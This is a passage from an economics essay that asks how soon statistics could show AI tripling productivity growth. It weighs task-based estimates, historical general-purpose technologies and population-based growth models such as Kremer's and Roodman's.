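This test establishes only that growth has risen above 1%. Telling a tripling from a doubling requires distinguishing 3% growth from 2%, which takes about twenty years if the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points and about six if it is 1 point. A forecasting question on whether average growth exceeded 3% over five years would still have a definite answer, but luck could easily decide that answer if the underlying rate were close to 3%.

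Five figures give only a rough estimate of the usual variation, and the calculation treats each year as independent of the last. The swings in the pandemic years partly cancelled out, which suggests that averages may stabilize sooner than the formula implies. But the test assumes that the observer knows when the rise began. Searching the record for a promising starting point produces more false alarms, so it requires stronger evidence.

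Publication adds a few more months of delay. The BLS released its first TFP estimate for 2025 in March 2026. If TFP growth tripled at the start of 2027, five years of figures would be available in about March 2032. This delay comes on top of any lag between the arrival of a new technology and its effect on productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that such a lag is normal for technologies that restructure an economy.

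#### Revisions and capacity utilisation

The first estimate of productivity growth is often wrong by a few tenths of a point. In *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), the BLS raised its figure for private-business TFP growth in 2024 from 1.3% to 1.5%, and its release the following March gave 1.6%. Quarterly figures change more. Quartz (2026) reported that the BLS had cut its estimate of annualised labour productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. The BLS later raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. The third-quarter figure will probably change too, because the government has since raised its estimate of annualised GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026).

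Errors of this size could not hide a two-point rise that lasted for years. They matter more for smaller changes, because some of them affect every year in the same direction and don't average out. BLS (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average labour productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That correction accounts for more than a quarter of the apparent improvement compared with 2007–2019.

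Changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines can also look like changes in technology. If orders surge and a factory runs its machines for ten hours a day instead of eight, its output rises but its capital stock doesn't. Staff may also work harder without recording more hours, as the economics newsletter The Overshoot points out. Growth accounting would attribute much of the extra output to TFP. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a TFP series adjusted for utilisation, using a method developed by the economist John Fernald. Poleg's *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* charts this series to June 2026 and finds no sustained acceleration since modern AI arrived.

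The result depends heavily on which measure of productivity is used. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides American history into periods of high and low productivity growth and calculates the probability of being in each. At the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth period was 57% using labour productivity and 21% using utilisation-adjusted TFP. One would expect this gap if firms had bought a lot of new equipment but were not yet much more efficient at using their inputs.

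The 1990s looked similar at the time. When the bank's economists reran the model with data only up to 1997, the probabilities were rising, with labour productivity again giving the stronger signal, but neither measure showed for certain that a boom had begun, though in hindsight it was well under way. Detecting the boom in 1997 would have been harder still, because the test used figures that statisticians have since corrected. But the high-growth period of the 1990s and early 2000s was a much smaller change than a tripling, so the delay then probably overestimates the delay in detecting transformative AI.

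*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon on American productivity. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, a period that allows ten years for the noise to average out. Growth averaged 2.2% until the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to average only about 1% from now on. Brynjolfsson could therefore win comfortably even if AI fell far short of the definition of transformative that he helped to write.

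Central banks cannot wait that long to set interest rates. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) called for attention to early indicators in the data and in businesses. One way to anticipate the statistics is to estimate AI's effect on individual tasks and add up the results.

### Estimates built up from tasks

The task-based method estimates productivity gains from cost savings. Suppose a set of tasks makes up a share *s* of all costs in the economy, and AI reduces the cost of those tasks by a fraction *c*. The cost of producing the same output then falls by a fraction *s* × *c*, and for small changes TFP rises by about the same percentage. If AI makes tasks that account for a tenth of all costs 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 2%. This is a one-time gain, spread over the years firms take to adopt the technology.

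Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known application. Acemoglu assumed that firms would profitably automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Early experiments with writers and customer-service staff suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so this implied a total saving of about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to 0.53%, arguing that the tasks in the experiments were unusually easy for AI to learn.

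Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, so critics have mostly disputed his inputs. The share of tasks came from studies of what AI could do in 2023, and the cost savings came from trials of models that are now several generations old. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements make models about three times as efficient every year and that new models can complete ever longer software projects. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method with their own reading of the evidence and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Their median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

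A deeper objection is that the method assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out products that do not exist yet and any effect of AI on the pace of research. These are the main reasons to expect a transformation. Acemoglu's caution about adoption has held up better, since few firms use AI intensively. But if Furman's estimate of half a point is right, AI has already delivered at least half the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years.

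The table converts several estimates into TFP growth, assuming a baseline of 1% and a capital share of one third. At that share, an extra 1.5 points of labour productivity growth corresponds to one extra point of TFP growth once capital has caught up. Furman's figure is a judgement about the whole economy, not a task-based calculation.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Extra TFP growth | Multiple of baseline |
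|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points of TFP | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 (peak) | 0.2 points of TFP | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 (median) | 0.68 points of TFP | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Furman, 2026 | 1 point of labour productivity | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Briggs and Kodnani, 2023 | 1.5 points of labour productivity | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 points of labour productivity | 1.2 | 2.2 |

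Korinek and colleagues cite Briggs and Kodnani's figure and describe the Penn Wharton estimate as comparable in size. But the Penn Wharton model's headline figure of 1.5% is the total increase in GDP by 2035, not an annual one. Anthropic's estimate is based on the time its Claude models appeared to save in 100,000 conversations, and it assumes that the whole economy adopts those models within ten years. In January 2026 the company lowered the estimate to roughly 1 percentage point after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% and rejects forecasts of 10%.

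None of these estimates reaches a multiple of three, and they may overstate the multiple by adding AI's contribution to an unchanged baseline. Part of the usual 1% productivity growth came from earlier waves of computing. If their contribution is fading, AI has to replace it before it can raise total growth.

The same method can also be used to calculate how much AI would have to cut costs to triple TFP growth. Raising growth from 1% to 3% for ten years would leave TFP about 22% higher than otherwise, which means producing a given output would have to cost 18% less. If AI affected only work that makes up half of all costs, it would have to make that work 36% cheaper. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4% per task, applying AI to every task in the economy would not be enough. Raising growth to 5% over the same period would require costs to fall by 32% overall, or by 64% if AI affected only half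 of all work by cost.

Such savings are easy to imagine for work that AI can do entirely by itself. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, goes well beyond the usual task-based estimates, and they compare it with models in which AI can do most human work. Sustaining the rise is the harder condition to meet. Once firms have adopted AI for every task where it saves money, the gain is complete and growth falls back to its old rate. To keep TFP growing by 3% for a second decade, AI would have to lower costs by another 18%, by getting better at the remaining tasks or by speeding up the research that produces new technology.

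## How long general-purpose technologies took to raise growth

Most inventions raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb. Once it had saturated its market, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer made it grow. A general-purpose technology has a longer effect. In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for such a technology: most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions possible in the industries that adopt it. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and AI is probably another, according to an IMF (2025) article.

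Economists can confidently call a technology general-purpose only after the fact. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, accept that the computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, and that the date of the change is debatable. They also mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had much of the necessary potential but have not become efficient enough to spread. A history of general-purpose technologies therefore leaves out promising ones that failed, and classifying AI as one is partly a forecast.

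Researchers also disagree about which technologies belong on the list. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, noted that other economists had extended it to the waterwheel, lasers and mass production, and doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions. The historian Alexander Field questions the whole category, arguing that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin can matter enormously, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and matters little. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen doesn't meet their definition because it has close substitutes. But their definition covers only technical characteristics, so a technology can meet it without raising growth by any particular amount.

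### Steam, electricity and computing

To estimate how much a technology contributed, economists use an extended form of growth accounting. It adds the effect of having more of the new equipment to the effect of producing the equipment or its services more efficiently:

contribution = (equipment's share of income × growth of equipment per worker) + (industry's output as a share of GDP × industry's TFP growth)

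Crafts (2004) applied this method to Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* and found that railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1850 and 1870. Of this, 0.12 points came from growth in railway capital per worker (5.9% a year, weighted by railway profits' 2.1% share of GDP) and 0.14 points came from TFP growth in railways (3.5% a year, weighted by railway output's 4.0% share of GDP).

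Steam had little effect on economic growth at first. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830. But steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income, so this increase added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. Steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830.

Early engines were also expensive to run. Watt's burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower, and in a Manchester cotton mill a horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Higher-pressure engines cut coal use to 5 pounds, but they needed better boilers and were not economical in textile mills until the 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost per horsepower had fallen to £8. Steam's total contribution to growth, including railways and steamships, peaked at 0.41 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, when British output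 grew about 2.4% a year. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

Electricity spread faster but still took decades. The first commercial power stations opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). The share had passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

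Factory design explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they used each one to turn the shaft for a group of machines and kept the old layout. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of production, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. Few owners would scrap a usable building to get these advantages, so the change did not come until the investment boom of the 1920s.

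TFP growth in American manufacturing then rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industries, which suggests a common cause. They attributed the acceleration partly to electricity and partly to the end of mass immigration, which had made labour much more expensive and led employers to hire more selectively and keep workers longer. Evidence from individual factories supports a role for electricity. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron found that North Carolina plants that electrified between 1905 and 1926 became more productive relative to those that did not, although better-run plants may have electrified sooner.

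Estimates of electricity's contribution to economy-wide growth in the 1920s depend on how economists account for factory redesign, which the formula above leaves out. Redesign was the most important part of the effect, but it is also the part economists measure least accurately. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, give 0.14 percentage points a year without it and 0.37 with it. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, gave 0.98 because he used a statistical estimate that individual motors alone added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth.

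Computing raised growth more than steam did, and sooner. The microchip dates from 1959, and in 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Yet Crafts and Woltjer estimate that computers, software and telecommunications contributed 0.77 percentage points a year to growth between 1974 and 1995, well above steam's peak contribution. The figure rose to 1.50 points between 1995 and 2004, then fell to 0.64. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. Part of computing's lead arises because price indexes for computers account for improvements in quality, while those for steam engines do not. Crafts estimated that this difference adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution, too little to explain its whole lead over steam.

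| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Peak period | Peak contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1769, Watt's patent | 1830, level with water power | 1850–1870 | 0.41 points |
| Electricity (US) | 1882, first commercial power stations | 1919, half of factory power | 1919–1929 | 0.37 points (0.98 in the older estimate) |
| Computing (US) | 1959, microchip | 1997, about half of workers use a computer at work | 1995–2004 | 1.50 points |

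Steam's peak period began 81 years after its starting point, compared with 37 years for electricity and 36 for computing. Computing made a large contribution to growth sooner than electricity did, but peaked about as late because its contribution kept rising. Steam took about 60 years to add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth and electricity took 37, while computing had passed that level by 1974 at the latest, within 15 years of the microchip. The lags also depend on the choice of starting point. Counting from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine, would add 57 years to steam's lag.

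### The productivity J-curve

Official figures can also understate a technology's effect while firms are preparing to use it, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* summarises their argument that a general-purpose technology can require large investments in organisation that statistics omit, with measured gains appearing only afterwards. Employees spend time redesigning procedures, retraining and preparing data. Statisticians count their hours as an input but mostly do not count the improved organisation as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the improved organisation helps to produce goods, but because statisticians never recorded it as capital, they attribute its contribution to TFP and measured productivity is too high.

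Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI. They then return to their usual jobs, and every worker makes 12 units a year.

| | Goods produced | Value of redesign work | Measured productivity against the start | Actual productivity against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Each year of redesign | 900 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
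| Afterwards | 1,200 | 0 | +20% | +16% |

The redesign cost 200 units of output in total. If it loses a tenth of its value each year and the owners expect a 10% return, using it costs 40 units a year. Subtracting that from the extra 200 units leaves a true gain of 160, or 16%. The measured growth rate is much more misleading than the measured level. It is −10% in the first year and +33% when the redesign ends, so a threshold on annual growth would produce a false alarm for a firm whose productivity had risen by only 16%.

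Firms redesign their work at different times, so productivity swings less across a whole economy than at a single firm. After adjusting for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed. That gap built up over decades, so it probably lowered measured growth by well under a percentage point a year.

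The J-curve could easily hide an effect as small as most economists forecast, but transformative AI that tripled TFP growth would not stay hidden for long. If TFP growth rose from 1% to 3% while the official figure stayed at 1%, firms would have to move a further 2% of output into unmeasured reorganisation every year. After five years they would be spending a tenth of output on it, or about $3 trillion a year in an economy the size of America's today. Data centres would not count towards this amount, because GDP already includes them.

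History fits the J-curve only loosely. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that American productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electrical era, which it dates from 1894, and the computer era, which it dates from 1971. But the 1970s slowdown coincided with two oil shocks, and Bekar and colleagues point out that only the earliest models of general-purpose technologies made a slowdown inevitable. Weak productivity growth today is consistent with either firms reorganising around AI or AI making little difference. To distinguish between these explanations, economists would need direct evidence of how much firms are spending on reorganisation.

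### Small effects and late figures

Past general-purpose technologies give little support to forecasts of explosive growth. None of them raised growth tenfold in the leading economy of its day. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors' definition of transformative AI requires total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least triple, which would take two extra percentage points from a base of 1%. Computing, the most powerful of the three technologies, contributed 1.50 points to growth at its peak, but only 0.72 points of that came from TFP, about a third of the increase required.

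TFP growth in American manufacturing rose about tenfold, from 0.5% to 5.3% a year, though the years before 1919 were unusually weak. But manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, and TFP growth in the economy as a whole roughly doubled, from about 0.8% to 1.6% a year. Electricity would therefore have counted as transformative under a tenfold threshold applied to single industries, but not under one applied to the national figures.

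The cumulative effects are modest too. Crafts estimates that steam raised British output per worker by about 28% between 1830 and 1910, a small part of the twentyfold rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Woltjer conclude that successive dominant technologies cannot explain long-run productivity growth. AI that only matched steam's effect on output would fall far short of a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

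The same history is a reason not to read too much into today's low growth figures. In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, steam was contributing almost nothing to growth. In 1915, electricity was adding about 0.1 points a year to American growth, and its best decade began four years later. Modern AI, counted from 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, is younger than either technology was then. If it took as long as electricity, it would reach its peak period in 2049. If it moved as fast as computing did in its early years, it would be adding at least 0.2 points a year by 2027, which ordinary fluctuations in growth would easily hide.

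The first of these lessons applies to AI only to the extent that AI is comparable to steam and electricity. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies usually change societies gradually. But he argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, the closest precedents will be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Steam replaced muscle and waterwheels, but people still did the rest of the work. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much AI will be able to do, which we cannot determine from the history of steam.

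AI might also change how fast people invent. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth at the time. The IMF article describes AI as a new method of invention too. If that is right, adding up AI's contribution as economists did for steam would miss its largest effect, which would take even longer to appear in growth figures.

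### Whether AI will spread faster

The Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* argues that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies (GPTs), will take decades to raise growth. People had to reorganise their work and build complementary equipment to benefit from steam, electricity and personal computers. One objection is that AI arrives as software on devices people already own and can do some of the reorganising itself. For example, an AI agent can write the program that connects it to a company's database, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

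The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's research, lists three causes of delay. The objection is strong for two of them, the gradual improvement of the technology and the slow fall in the price of equipment. In Manchester, the price of steam power did not fall between 1800 and 1830, whereas algorithmic improvements alone make AI models about three times as efficient every year. The evidence is much less favourable to AI on the third cause, the time that organisations take to change.

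By late 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than a billion people were using AI. No earlier general-purpose technology reached so many people so quickly. But Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms still used it lightly or not at all. Even wide use does not guarantee a large effect. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly but that their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years. Using a chatbot in an otherwise unchanged job is like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shaft.

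Programming is the best place to look for faster change. Its product is digital, tests can catch many mistakes automatically, and programmers can use AI to improve their own tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were probably not careless. But developers can easily raise this count by splitting work into smaller pieces, and they have more reason to do so when management has demanded a higher number. The count also doesn't measure how much useful software customers got.

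Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes up about 36% of the work and nothing else changes, making it 2.8 times as fast would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. Even instant coding would make them only about 1.6 times as frequent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. Another explanation, which also fits the figures for activity and releases, is that much of the additional code was less valuable than what programmers wrote before.

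Either way, the gains stalled in an industry that had no factories to rebuild. This is evidence that human organisation can slow AI's effects even where installing it costs almost nothing. Even so, a 30% rise in finished products is large by historical standards. If every industry achieved the same within three years, it would add about nine percentage points to annual growth, six times computing's contribution at its peak. The limit may also ease as AI takes over reviewing and testing. Releases would then begin to catch up with coding activity, which should be visible in software repositories well before it noticeably affects GDP. Downloads might still lag, since they depend on how much new software people want.

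## Population-based models of long-run growth

Steam, electricity and computing each had a modest effect on growth, yet the world economy now grows many times faster than it did two thousand years ago. Population-based models attribute this acceleration to an increase in the number of people who can have ideas. They also imply that growth could accelerate again if machines began to produce ideas. The best-known version, from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), assumes that more people produce more ideas and that better technology lets more people survive.

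### Kremer's model

Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can copy its design, and the design costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can benefit from all of them. Technology, *A*, therefore grows at a rate proportional to population, *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person:

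growth rate of A = g × p

The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Total output is A × pᵅ. Because land is limited, α is less than one, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A / p¹⁻ᵅ. Whenever better technology lifts it above subsistence, the population grows until output per person is back where it started. For that to happen, p¹⁻ᵅ has to rise by the same percentage as A, which gives:

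growth rate of p = growth rate of A / (1 − α) = c × p, where c = g / (1 − α)

The growth rate of the population is thus proportional to its size. Starting from a population of p₀, the solution is:

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − c × p₀ × t)

The formula goes to infinity at t = 1 / (c × p₀), when the denominator reaches zero. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the level. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and never reaches infinity.

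Suppose each billion people add half a percentage point to annual population growth. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before:

| Population | Annual growth rate | Time until it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 100 years |
| 2 billion | 1% | 50 years |
| 4 billion | 2% | 25 years |
| 8 billion | 4% | 12.5 years |

The times add up to 200 years, after which the population would be infinite. The population actually took about 125 years to grow from one billion to two, about 45 to grow from two to four, and nearly 50 to grow from four to eight. The example roughly matches history until the 1970s and then fails badly.

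In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a forecast that Kremer presumed was a joke. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion and is growing by less than 1% a year.

### Evidence from population and isolated regions

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which he divided into 37 periods. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts. Leaving out the data before 200 BC barely changed the slope. Kremer also estimated the power of population that best explained growth and got values from 0.9 to 1.4, a range that includes the model's value of one.

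The world had fewer than a billion people until the nineteenth century, so most of the data points cluster near zero and the last two centuries largely determine the slope. Kremer addressed this by giving longer periods more weight, and the relationship was then statistically significant in every sample that ran from one million BC to any date after 4000 BC. This weighting helps only if the early population estimates are reliable.

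A second test compares isolated regions and does not depend on growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If all these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced further. Kremer set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, then compared the model's predictions with estimates for about 1500.

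| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and farming, which mainland Australia lacked. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

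This is good evidence that isolated groups advance faster when they are larger, but it gives little support to the exact formula. The prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low. To match the Old World, Kremer also had to assume that growth responds to population about six times as strongly as in the regression. The five regions also differ in climate, crops and animals, any of which could have mattered more than the number of inventors.

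### Ideas that get harder to find

Kremer's research equation implies that technology should advance twice as fast when twice as many people work on it. After the Second World War the number of researchers rose steeply, but productivity growth did not. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a more general equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as:

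increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the equation is the same as Kremer's.

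Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

This rate is constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ × growth in researchers = β × growth in technology. Therefore:

steady growth in technology = λ × growth in researchers / β

Economists call models like this one semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only if the number of researchers keeps rising, however large it already is.

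Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a fall in research productivity of 7% a year, according to their work as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020). Van Reenen (2017), a co-author, reports in a summary of the same title that research productivity fell about 5% a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for medical advances against cancer and heart disease. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their finding that research productivity has halved every 13 years in the American economy as a whole.

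Research productivity for chips fell by only about 14% per doubling of chip density. Annual declines make chips look like the worst case because density doubled about every two years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, puts λ/β at about 5 for chips and, from Bloom and colleagues' estimates, at about 1/3 for the whole economy.

A ratio of 1/3 means that technology eventually rises with the cube root of the number of researchers. If that number grows by 3% a year, technology grows by about 1% a year. If it doubles once and then stays fixed, technology ends up 26% higher than it would have been, and the extra growth fades.

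### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Kremer's explanation is that people can have only so many children, so once technology improved faster than population could keep up, incomes rose above subsistence and richer parents chose smaller families. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures cited in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

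People continued to produce ideas, but the extra output raised living standards and no longer increased the population. Research could still expand faster than the population as a growing share of people became scientists and engineers, but that share cannot rise forever. On this account, growth should eventually slow unless research gets another source of workers.

US history fits poorly with any theory that ties economic growth closely to population. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per head has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. A rising share of people working in research could explain this, but only if it happened to offset slower population growth for two centuries. Roodman concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than the steady growth of the industrial era.

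### How AI workers could restore the loop

A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run the copy on, whereas a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. The argument that AI would restart the acceleration has five premises:

1. More research effort produces better technology.
2. AI systems can do all the research that people do.
3. The number of AI researchers can grow as fast as the world builds computers for them.
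4. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computers.
5. Each round adds enough researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If all five are true, growth again depends on the size of the economy, as it did in Kremer's model, except that a larger economy produces more computers instead of more children.

The effect of extra research effort is less certain than the history suggests. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues could estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Both may be large, or both may be close to zero because research consists mainly of steps that must happen in sequence. In the second case, even a vast number of AI researchers would speed up progress only a little.

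The premise that AI can do all the research is the most vulnerable to bottlenecks. Some knowledge comes only from making and selling things, so a large population of brilliant AI researchers might run short of new information and have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

The supply of virtual researchers is easier to estimate. Trammell and Korinek assume that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations per second and that AI software becomes as capable and efficient as the brain. Under these assumptions, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending could also grow, since information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP.

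The last premise fails on Bloom and colleagues' ratio if AI automates research but not production. Human workers would still limit output, and output would limit the number of computers. Replacing researchers in Jones's equation with computers, whose number rises with output, gives:

steady growth in technology = λ × population growth / (β − λ)

If λ/β is 1/3, technology grows half as fast as population when computers do the research, compared with a third as fast when people do it. With population growth of 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Growth could surge temporarily by a large amount while companies moved computers into research, but the feedback loop would not sustain itself.

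Automating production as well makes a self-sustaining loop much more likely. Trammell and Korinek derive a condition for hyperbolic growth when machines do all the research but people still do some of the other work. If each input keeps a fixed share of income and the ratio applies to total factor productivity (TFP), the condition simplifies to:

capital's share of income + λ/β > 1

If λ/β is 1/3, capital's share would have to exceed two-thirds, far above the figure of about 38% implied by American productivity statistics for 2025. But the economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that research productivity fell partly because research expanded to include less able people. Correcting for this, they put λ/β at about 3/5. An AI company could avoid this decline in ability by copying its best system. Capital's share would then have to exceed only 40%, close to its present level.

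If machines can do all the work in the economy, they can build more machines without human labor. Better technology then makes the stock of machines grow faster, and with it the number of AI researchers, so growth accelerates for any positive ratio. The case for renewed acceleration is therefore much stronger if AI can replace people in factories and on building sites as well as in laboratories.

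Even then, growth would not have to be hyperbolic. Ord shows that some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date. Reaching infinity at a finite date requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, and a chip factory takes years to build. The same equation can also describe AI that improves only its own software, without any new computers.

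### Roodman's curve and Hanson's jumps

Roodman fitted a version of the hyperbolic model to gross world product (GWP), *Y*, since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. The shocks carry forward, so an early epidemic could delay later inventions by centuries. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model's median date for infinite output, starting from 2019 output, is 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a more useful forecast from the same model, a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

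Recent growth has been well below the model's predictions. On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1 / (B × years until output becomes infinite). With 28 years left in 2019, the model implies growth of about 6.5% that year, roughly twice the actual rate. For 2026 it implies close to 9%, but growth was about 3%. Restarting the model from today's output would move the date of infinite output to about 2051. Roodman also found that output has fallen further behind the model's predictions in each decade since 1960.

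Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated explosion in output turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that both an AI boom and a catastrophe deserve more weight than conventional forecasts give them.

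*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) replaced the smooth curve with a few separate jumps. In Hanson's preferred version, revised in 2000, the economy has passed through three modes, each with its own constant growth rate.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
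| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

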